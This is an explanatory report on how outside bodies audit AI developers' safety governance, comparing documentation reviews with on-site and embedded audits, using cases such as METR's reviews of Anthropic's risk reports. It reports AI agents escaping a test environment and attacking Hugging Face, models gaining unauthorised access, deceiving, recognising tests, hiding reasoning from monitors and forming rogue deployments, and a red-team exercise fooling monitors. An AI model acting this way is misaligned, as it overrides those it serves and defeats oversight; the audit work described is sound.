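# External audits of AI developers' safety governance: documentation reviews, on-site audits and how intensive they should be

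## What an audit of safety governance examines

In an external audit of an AI developer's safety governance, an independent outside body assesses whether the developer's claims about its safety work are true and whether its practices meet stated criteria. The audit examines the organisation's internal safety governance, meaning the policies, roles, decision procedures, controls and oversight it uses to manage the risks of its AI systems. Financial auditors and aviation certifiers have done comparable work for decades, but the practice is young in AI. In September 2026, executives of six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

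### One release, examined

An auditor may well have to determine whether a developer followed its own release procedure for a given model. This question came up in public in February 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a coding model named GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI has a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for, which safeguards it applies and who decides. Other developers have similar policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found that each includes tests for capabilities that could enable severe harm, security and deployment measures that follow when a model comes near those capabilities, and conditions for halting.

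OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that, under this framework, the company will not release a model it rates High in any risk area until it has put safeguards in place. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

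The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking its own rules (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that a High rating for cybersecurity also triggers safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only where high cyber risk coincides with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the policy group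 Encode, had read the relevant documents and saw no ambiguity in them.

This dispute already has the elements of an audit. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014) defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion about some subject matter, measured against criteria, so that intended users other than the responsible party can have more confidence in it. Here the responsible party is OpenAI, and the criteria are the text of the Preparedness Framework as it stood on the day of release. The evidence would be the proxy test results, the dated record of the advisory group's decision and the logs that show when each safeguard went live. California's attorney general is one intended user, because a state law known as SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Customers and insurers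 also have an interest.

The Midas Project based its argument on published documents. An auditor with the internal records could establish whether the advisory group reached its view before or after the release, and whether the proxy tests supported that view. Where the wording is so ambiguous that careful readers disagree about what a criterion requires, more evidence will not settle whether the developer met it, and the auditor should report the wording itself as a finding.

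There is a weakness in using a developer's own framework as the yardstick, which is that a modest or vague framework is easy to follow. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a version of this point when he described SB 53 as asking little more than a voluntary plan of the company's choice, honestly communicated. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how such audits should work, therefore want auditors to compare practice with regulation and the industry's best practice as well. (Many of its authors work at organisations that carry out or promote third-party assessment.)

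### Evaluations, ratings and inspections

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance. An audit may involve both "verification", which they use to mean confirming a specific claim, and "evaluation", which they use to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. The field uses these terms loosely, and "evaluation" commonly means a test in which researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses.

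A governance audit can use a model evaluation as one piece of evidence, but the audit has a broader scope. For example, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers outsiders who rerun a developer's tests, review its methods or trace its reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion. It expressly excludes broader auditing practices and regulatory compliance. A governance auditor would also check whether the people whose approval the procedure requires gave it, when they gave it, and what information they had.

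Internal auditors can ask the same questions as external auditors. The governance risks listed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) include board oversight, safety committees, release gates, escalation and override controls, which is close to what an external audit examines. But internal auditors work for the company, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies seldom share the results.

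Public ratings depend largely on what developers disclose. They are cheap to produce and allow comparison across companies, but raters cannot see whether a developer's practice matches its published policy, and they usually cannot tell whether it has softened or withheld an unfavourable result.

Government inspectors act under public authority and do not need an invitation, whereas most auditors of AI developers work by agreement and deliver an opinion. Verma and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, provide for inspections.

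### How a model can pass and the process fail

Suppose a developer's procedure requires safety tests on the final version of a model and a committee decision before launch. The model passes every test, but the testers used a version from three weeks earlier, engineers have since given the model access to new tools, and the committee met the day after launch. Even if the model is harmless, the release process failed, and the same failures could let a dangerous model through next time.

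Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In 2026 it released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said Google had run additional ones, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, from which the article infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on a new model. That inference could be wrong, and Google's tests may have been good. An auditor with the deployment records could determine which model the public was using and which one the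 testers had examined.

In an earlier case, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model, without a key safety report that critics said it had publicly committed to publishing.

Brundage and colleagues call the underlying mistake an abstraction error: the auditor reaches a correct finding about one part and treats it as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways to make it:

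- The auditor examines the flagship product and overlooks internal research models or special versions for particular customers.
- The model stays the same while its filters, tools or routing change, so that the tested configuration is no longer the one in use.
- Components that are safe alone become unsafe in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat works through a long chain of tool calls.
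- The public interface is well defended and the stored model weights behind it are not.

The first of these fits the worst known incident at OpenAI fairly well. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes, in experiments, protections that it builds into its released models. If so, even a thorough audit confined to the public version of ChatGPT could have reached a favourable conclusion and missed the absence of these protections in experiments.

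### Who the auditors are

How much an outside body can learn about a developer depends first on what it can demand. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio can demand only what the developer has agreed to give them, and they sometimes get less. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test a model called Astra, but SecureBio received four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least twenty business days are often necessary.

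Accounting, consulting and certification firms work under contract too. They can insist on the evidence their professional standards require and withhold a favourable opinion if they do not get it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and records, and that neither background qualifies a person for the whole job. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in this argument. Still, she rightly objects that the signatories of the White House pledge did not define who may assess them or what independence requires, so two companies could keep it with audits of very different rigour.

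Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. They too rely largely on developers' consent. The US government has access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements with those companies, according to CGTN (2026).

Regulators and prosecutors can compel developers to hand over material, but developers may still not provide everything requested. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and no court has yet ruled on the matter. The European Union's notified bodies,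 independent organisations that member states designate, fall between these authorities and other private assessors. Developers of certain high-risk AI systems need a notified body's assessment before they may sell them, which gives these bodies leverage that other private assessors lack.

An international body, if states created one, could demand what those states had agreed to allow and no more.

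### How much confidence a conclusion carries

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. Accountants distinguish two degrees, which ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) explains for sustainability reports. For limited assurance, the auditor performs fewer procedures and states the conclusion in negative form, while reasonable assurance requires more extensive procedures and a positive conclusion. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a negative conclusion would be roughly "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company released the model without the required safeguards", which an auditor can truthfully write after checking relatively little. A positive conclusion would be "in our opinion, the company followed its release procedure".

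An audit's conclusion is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues note that the public persistently believes a financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors have a more modest task. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for AI developers and expect auditors at the lower two to catch mistakes more readily than deliberate deception.

Confidence also depends on what the auditor tested. Suppose a developer has a rule that no model rated High can be released until a safety committee has approved its safeguards. To test the design of this control, the auditor reads the rule and assesses whether it would work if everyone followed it, including whether the trigger is clear, whether the committee can refuse approval, and whether an urgent launch could bypass it. To test its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it works in practice over time, the auditor checks that each release in the past year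 was approved beforehand, then checks the system logs to confirm that the approved safeguards were running. Accountants often test routine controls by sampling, but a developer has few enough major releases that an auditor can check them all, and a single exception matters a good deal.

At the second of the four levels in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors review release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff to learn how people actually make decisions, as opposed to how policy requires them to. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns both design and operation. An ambiguous trigger is a design flaw, and OpenAI admits the ambiguity. Whether its staff departed from the rule as they understood it is a question about operation. California's allegations about the Hugging Face attack also concern operation. The state says OpenAI had assured the public of constant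 oversight but ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had left the test environment.

### Where the auditor sits and how much the auditor sees

Audit form is where an audit takes place and what kind of evidence the auditor uses. In a documentation review, the auditor relies on records and written answers that the developer supplies, sometimes with remote interviews. In an on-site audit, the auditors work on the premises or inside the developer's internal systems and gather evidence themselves. Audit intensity is separate from form. It is how long, broad and deep the audit is, and how little the auditor relies on the developer's word. On-site audits are often more intense than documentation reviews, as people tend to assume.

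A one-day visit can qualify as an on-site audit even if almost nothing in it would reveal a failure. The assessors might watch a presentation, meet two managers the company chose, walk through an office and leave with a signed letter saying that the company followed its release procedure. Such a letter is a management representation, a formal statement that the auditor accepts without independent proof.

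A documentation review can be intense even if the auditors never visit the developer. Suppose the developer gives them the full logs of its release, testing and monitoring systems for the past six months. The auditors can match every public launch to an approval, look for gaps in the numbering of the records and find alerts that nobody answered. But because the developer produced the logs, the auditors need some way to check that they are complete, and the logs will not include conversations that nobody wrote down. If the auditors log in and extract the records themselves, the audit is effectively an on-site one, even though they work remotely.

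An arrangement can give outside assessors extensive technical evidence but limited access to staff and internal communications. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff of four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Assessors at Apollo Research, one of the four, have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can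 ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet. These limits may matter little for a study of how a model behaves, but they matter more for an audit of governance, because messages and unplanned conversations are where an outsider would see how a release decision was actually made.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits mainly by duration, access and method, and set no rule about where the auditor works. But they expect developers to show some sensitive material only on site, to part of the audit team and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. An auditor working only remotely could not examine that material.

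## What a documentation review can and cannot establish

In a documentation review, auditors can find out whether a developer's rules are sound on paper and whether its records agree with those rules and with one another. Gaps in the records and conduct that nobody wrote down make even simple claims harder to check.

### One claim, followed through a review

Suppose a developer writes in its yearly safety report, "We applied our release gate to every model we launched." A release gate is a step at which certain people must approve a model before its release can proceed. A team of auditors sets out to check, from its own office, whether the developer applied the gate to a model it launched on 4 March.

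The auditors begin by setting the criteria, because the claim is too loose to test without them. They use the version of the safety framework in force on 4 March to work out what counts as a launch, including whether a preview for ten customers or use by the developer's own engineers does, who has to approve it and what those people must have read first. Developers sometimes publish material that helps with this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment. The auditors and the developer should agree on the criteria in writing before any records change hands, because afterwards both will be tempted to choose whichever reading the records satisfy.

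Next, the auditors request this launch's test results with the identifier of the model tested, the papers that went to the approving committee, its minutes, the approval itself, the deployment log, the safeguard settings on launch day and any waivers. They also need a list of the year's launches, since the claim covers all of them. The best records are those that staff made at the time, exported from the original system with their timestamps. A summary written for the audit may help the auditors navigate the records, but it is a poor substitute for them.

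The auditors then compare the claim with the records. They look for an approval that supports the claim, and they search the deployment log for launches that have no approval. The second search is how they would catch a skipped gate, since a developer can truthfully produce twelve approvals for a year in which it launched thirteen models. For the March launch, the order of events looks right because the committee approved the model at 16:00 on 3 March and the first customers used it at 09:00 the next day. But the identifier in the test results differs from the one in the deployment log.

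So the auditors send the developer a written question, and the developer replies that engineers fixed a formatting error after the tests and that the committee knew about it. The auditors can check the fix against the record of changes to the model. If the minutes do not mention the fix, the claim that the committee knew is a management representation. In good written questions, auditors ask for a document or a named person to support each answer. They also ask directly about exceptions, such as whether anyone launched a model without approval for any reason, because a company can describe its policy accurately and at length without mentioning them.

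Remote interviews come next. The auditors talk separately to the committee's chair, the head of testing and the engineer who was on duty at the launch. They ask each to recount what happened, and only then show them any records. If the chair has never heard of the formatting fix, the developer's answer was wrong. Interviews can also reveal things that nobody writes in the minutes, such as whether the chair felt able to refuse. But the developer usually knows who is talking to the auditors, and may have chosen the interviewees.

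Last, the auditors state what they took on trust. An honest conclusion might read: "The committee approved this model 17 hours before launch. The tests covered an earlier version, and change records support the developer's statement that only formatting differed. We relied on the developer for the completeness of its list of launches." If the conclusion said only that "the developer applied its release gate", readers would not know what to doubt.

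### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed public examples of this kind of work in AI are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In a risk report, the company argues from evidence that the danger from its models is low, much as in a safety case. METR mostly examined whether the argument held up, and focused less on whether staff had followed procedures. A governance auditor would ask different questions but would also depend on the developer for records and answers.

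The first review was a pilot and covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unusually good material: the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour and the internal evidence behind an earlier safety ruling. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment depended on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, and that Anthropic knew of nothing else essential that it had not shared.

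One of Anthropic's answers on the checklist was unreliable. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's monitors check this reasoning for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead METR, but Anthropic had not checked its first answer enough, and that answer would have stood if METR had not followed up.

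METR had less success checking the answers against what employees knew. It got permission to interview staff who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. This gap is important because the estimates were among the few redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment.

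Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 could in theory be pursuing bad aims without spelling them out in its written reasoning. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its safety tests as tests. Neither objection changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

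The next review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much auditors can learn from written questions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again supplied the unredacted report and a draft of its internal critique, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. For instance, Anthropic had used an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to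 expect undetected errors in the company's other experiments.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections. It thought Anthropic's behavioural tests might be too weak to detect misalignment, because the model could probably recognise artificial scenarios and outsiders had seen the model cheat and deceive in ways those tests had missed. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do, since the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

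That survey is a good example of why auditors should trace a claim back to the record. Anthropic had asked participants whether Opus 4.6, given better tools around it, could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that 0 of 16 thought so. In March, METR pointed out that five had originally answered otherwise, with three saying it was likely and two that it was already possible. As METR then understood it, all five had changed their answers after the company contacted them.

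Two months later METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which used the same survey. This time METR had the survey questions, details of the follow-up, another internal critique and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its research pace. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five had never directly given a negative answer, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

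The survey had more serious faults than the miscount. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so participants who put the chance at 49% and at zero would have ticked the same box. Anthropic had also followed up only with participants whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but METR had seen only summaries of those conversations. METR also objected to the reasoning built on the survey, arguing that ruling out full automation was not enough because AI could speed up research dangerously while people still directed it.

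METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Without this outside evidence, METR wrote, it would have requested much more information and might have classed some issues as critical. An auditor of governance rarely has such evidence, because people who use a model can observe how it behaves but not whether a committee met before its release.

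Anthropic could also redact confidential information from both 2026 reviews and veto their publication. METR says that the company did not veto anything and that the only redaction, a rewording of one minor issue in the March review, did not affect any major conclusion. METR wants future arrangements to allow redactions but not vetoes. An outsider who sees only published reviews cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one to be published, although this does not make the published findings wrong.

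Reviews can also be much less thorough than these. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and describes the work as "relatively lightweight". *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the same August report, also drew on extensive internal data and judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

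### Why auditors start with documents, and where documents fail

Documents are a sensible place to start. Auditors can read them without desks at the developer's office or accounts on its systems, and the developer's staff can answer questions when it suits them. METR did much of its work with Anthropic through a shared messaging channel. Reading the records first also saves time during any later visit, because the auditors already know which decisions to ask about and who made them.

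A documentation review can save time, but sometimes not much. METR published its March 2026 review about a month after receiving the draft report. The pilot, however, took ten weeks, almost as long as the roughly 11 weeks METR spent on internal data and staff interviews for its later high-access work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Slow exchanges of questions and drafts can use up the time auditors save by not working on site.

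Security is a stronger argument. Every outsider with access to a developer's systems gives attackers another way in, and auditors are targets too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A documentation review reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the auditors still hold confidential files. For the most sensitive files, an on-site audit can even be safer, because documents that auditors read on the developer's premises never have to leave them.

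But the records can mislead an auditor in three ways. First, they may be incomplete without the developer knowing it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. They found a fourth incident in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

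An auditor who had accepted the July search as complete would have repeated its error. But the missing transcripts were found because an outsider was about to receive the records, so requesting records is sometimes more useful than reading them.

Records can also describe a control that is not working. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in its classifiers, the automated filters it uses against misuse. To find the gap, auditors would have needed the filters' operating logs and a reason to look at them.

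A second weakness is that people write differently when they expect an auditor to read the result. The writers of a risk report select and arrange evidence to support a conclusion, and they revise the report when reviewers object. In the pilot, METR's list of issues shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant by the final version, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. That improved the report, but the final text is a poor guide to how carefully the company had reasoned before the review. For its 2026 reviews, METR therefore published one assessment of the report as it first received it and another of the revised version, and it recommends the first. Governance auditors should do the same with policies and minutes, keeping the first version they receive and recording every later change.

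Finally, much of what matters in a release decision is never recorded. If the minutes state only that a committee "discussed the test results and approved the release", an auditor cannot tell whether its members argued for three hours or approved the model in five minutes. This is true even when the records are honest and complete, and more documents of the same kind would not help.

### How certifiers combine the two

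Certifiers of management systems have long dealt with these limits by splitting a company's first certification audit into two stages, as the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires. This international standard applies to bodies that certify companies against standards such as ISO 9001 for quality or ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documentation, talk to staff and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2, the main audit. They check, among other things, that it is carrying out internal audits and that its management reviews the system. They then tell the company about any areas of concern that could count as failures in stage 2 and give it time to fix them. In stage 2, the auditors visit the company's sites to examine whether staff have put the system into practice and whether it is effective.

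Two features of this arrangement would suit AI developers. First, stage 1 does not end in a certificate, so nobody can present good policies as proof of good practice. Second, every company that is ready for stage 2 goes on to it, so a visit is routine and carries no accusation. If auditors visited only when they were suspicious, developers would have good reason to resist.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the company learns in stage 1 where the auditors will look, which helps a company that wants to hide its problems as much as one that wants to fix them. Certification auditors mainly check conformity to a standard, and a company that sets out to deceive them has a fair chance of succeeding.

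### Remote review in the drug industry

In March 2020 the pandemic led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to postpone most inspections of drug factories. Instead, it requested records from manufacturers, tested samples of drugs and relied on inspections by foreign regulators. From 2021 it also offered remote evaluations, in which its staff could watch live video from a factory and interview employees. This evidence was enough for the FDA to decide on some new drugs, but decisions on others had to wait until inspectors could travel.

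The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that the FDA treated inspections by certain European regulators as equivalent to its own. The FDA considered the other substitutes, including records requests, useful but not equivalent to an inspection.

This was the agency's professional judgement, and no one had tested it by sending inspectors to the same factories after a remote review to count the faults it had missed. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because drug inspectors look for dirt, leaks and careless handling, which have no equivalent in an AI developer's release process, and far more of the evidence about a release is digital. A remote auditor with direct access to a developer's logs may therefore miss less than a remote drug inspector does. But drug inspectors also visit to check whether the records are genuine. At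 one plant in India in late 2022, FDA inspectors reported finding a truck full of bags of shredded documents, which a records request would not have revealed.

### When to move on site

A move on site is justified when an open question could change the audit's conclusion and the auditors could settle it by being there. Both conditions matter. A visit will not make a vague framework any clearer, and a spelling mistake in the minutes is not worth a journey. The failures described above suggest six findings that should normally lead to a visit, or to direct access to the systems concerned:

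- A record that should exist is missing, or a log has a gap, and the developer cannot explain it with other records from the time. The auditors should extract the log themselves.
- Two sources conflict on a point that matters, as when the deployment log shows a launch before the approval.
- The conclusion depends on a statement that the auditors cannot check from outside. Anthropic's estimates of computing power were in this position in METR's pilot review.
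- The developer supplies summaries although the originals exist.
- The developer corrects an important answer only after the auditors press for details. It deserves credit for the correction, but the auditors now know that some of its answers went out unchecked, and should test the others at the source.
- The control depends on conduct that leaves no record, such as whether a committee member can refuse a launch without suffering for it.

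The last finding will turn up in almost every audit of a release gate, because a gate works only to the extent that the people in charge of it are free to block a release. No list of triggers can catch a developer that has concealed a failure well, since its records will be complete and consistent and its staff will give matching answers. If auditors go on site only when the documents look bad, they will visit careless and candid developers but miss the skilled deceivers. When a claim matters as much as "we applied our release gate to every model we launched", auditors should plan some on-site work from the start and use the documents to decide where to begin.

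## What on-site audits and embedded evaluators add

On-site auditors can choose which records to inspect, question staff before they have prepared answers, and watch them make decisions. This lets auditors test claims about conduct that documents don't record. How much of this they can do depends on the terms of access, and the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered outsiders in late 2026 differ considerably.

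### What presence makes possible

The developer in the earlier example claimed to have applied its release gate to every model it launched. The auditors, working from their own office, could not tell whether the committee's approval was more than a formality, and they relied on the developer for the list of launches. Suppose they now spend several weeks at the developer's offices, with accounts on its internal systems, while it prepares its next launch.

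On-site evaluators can sit in on the committee's meeting and see how long the members discuss the test results, whether anyone has read them, and whether the sales team has already promised customers a launch date. This is better evidence than a later account because nobody in the room knows yet which details will matter. A committee that knows outsiders are watching will probably prepare more carefully than usual, so one meeting proves little. Keeping up that extra care for months is harder, especially when a launch is late.

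The auditors can also choose their own records. They can search the deployment system for every model that served a customer or an employee and look for the matching approvals, rather than asking for a list of launches. They still depend on the system's records being complete, but not on somebody's summary of them.

Auditors also get answers faster on site. When the auditors noticed that the tested model and the launched model had different identifiers, they had to send a written question and wait. On site, they could have asked the engineer to show them the change that afternoon, before colleagues had agreed on a reply. In METR's pilot review of Anthropic, the company corrected an important answer only because METR asked for details. An auditor who waits a week for each reply will ask for fewer details.

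Being on site also makes it easier for auditors to speak to staff without a manager present. An open call for volunteers in METR's pilot produced one interview, whereas an auditor who has lunch in the building meets people who would not answer such a call. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

But employees also have to feel safe talking to auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this characterisation. Whoever is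 right, employees who believe Balesni's account will tell an auditor less, so an audit's written terms should protect them.

Finally, auditors can compare written policy with what staff do. The policy may require two people to approve a change, while in practice the second person approves whatever the first has signed. Practice can also be better than the policy. For example, engineers may hold a careful review that no rule requires and that would stop if one of them left.

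Some evidence suggests that on-site evaluators find faults that a documentation review would miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026, playing the part of a misbehaving model and attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. METR also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and made new findings there too. A documentation review could have established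 that the monitors existed and what they were for, but not how well they withstood an attack. However, both exercises tested technical controls, and neither examined how managers make decisions.

### Visits, inspections and residence

A short visit suits a narrow question, such as whether a monitor works or whether staff followed the procedure for one launch. Its weakness is that the developer knows when it will end and can often delay an awkward decision until then.

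In a recurring inspection, auditors return to ask the same questions and check whether the developer fixed what they found last time. This is the natural way to test operating effectiveness over a year. Inspections can also be timed to events instead of fixed dates. For tests of models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested intervals tied to events that raise risk, such as a major update or new tools. An auditor of governance could likewise return after a developer rewrites its safety framework or replaces the head of its safety committee.

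Embedded evaluators stay for months. They see the work between milestones and learn whom to ask, so they are best placed to find out how people reach decisions. They also cost the most and are the most exposed to the company's influence. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that some investigations need sustained on-site work with sensitive systems, while others can rely on released models or public documents.

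### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, falls between a documentation review and an embedded audit. It covers February and March of that year and examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm.

According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. To assess means, or what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies about how their staff used agents. To assess motive, or whether agents would try anything harmful, it collected incidents, including some that the companies had reported only to METR. To assess opportunity, which depends on the safeguards, it combined information from the companies with its own experiments,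 including the three weeks inside Anthropic. METR visited only one of the four companies, so the assessment was mostly remote.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

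Each company received a private report. The public report covers all four companies and is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report.

In a progress report to its supporters, METR says the breadth and access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR is judging its own work here, but the design does have an advantage over a review tied to one model's launch, which misses what happens between launches. METR assesses a company at a given time, with whatever models the company is using internally, and can repeat the assessment later.

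METR's assessment would have one important weakness as an audit of governance. Its case that monitors can rely on the models' written reasoning rested partly on the companies' own statements that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. These are management representations, and Anthropic had given METR an unreliable answer the year before on the closely related matter of training pressure. An auditor inside the company could have checked the training records.

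### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI developers host outside evaluators in their offices. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, after negotiations over who would control publication. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can assess governance, including safety practices and risk management, as well as models.

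Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six METR researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. This encouragement helps, but it is weaker than a right to private interviews, which METR had proposed the day before the announcement.

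The press accounts differ on the restrictions that apply to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the technical design of the models). Reuters says that these categories "will remain off limits". An earlier version of the Reuters story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes them as grounds for redaction, which would mean that METR could read the material but not publish it.

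In the Frontier Risk Report, METR relied on information about architecture to show that each company's best model could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them out. If METR can no longer see such information at Anthropic, it will have to take Anthropic's word for this. Excluding legally privileged material may matter more for governance, because much of the frank discussion after a serious incident is likely to involve lawyers.

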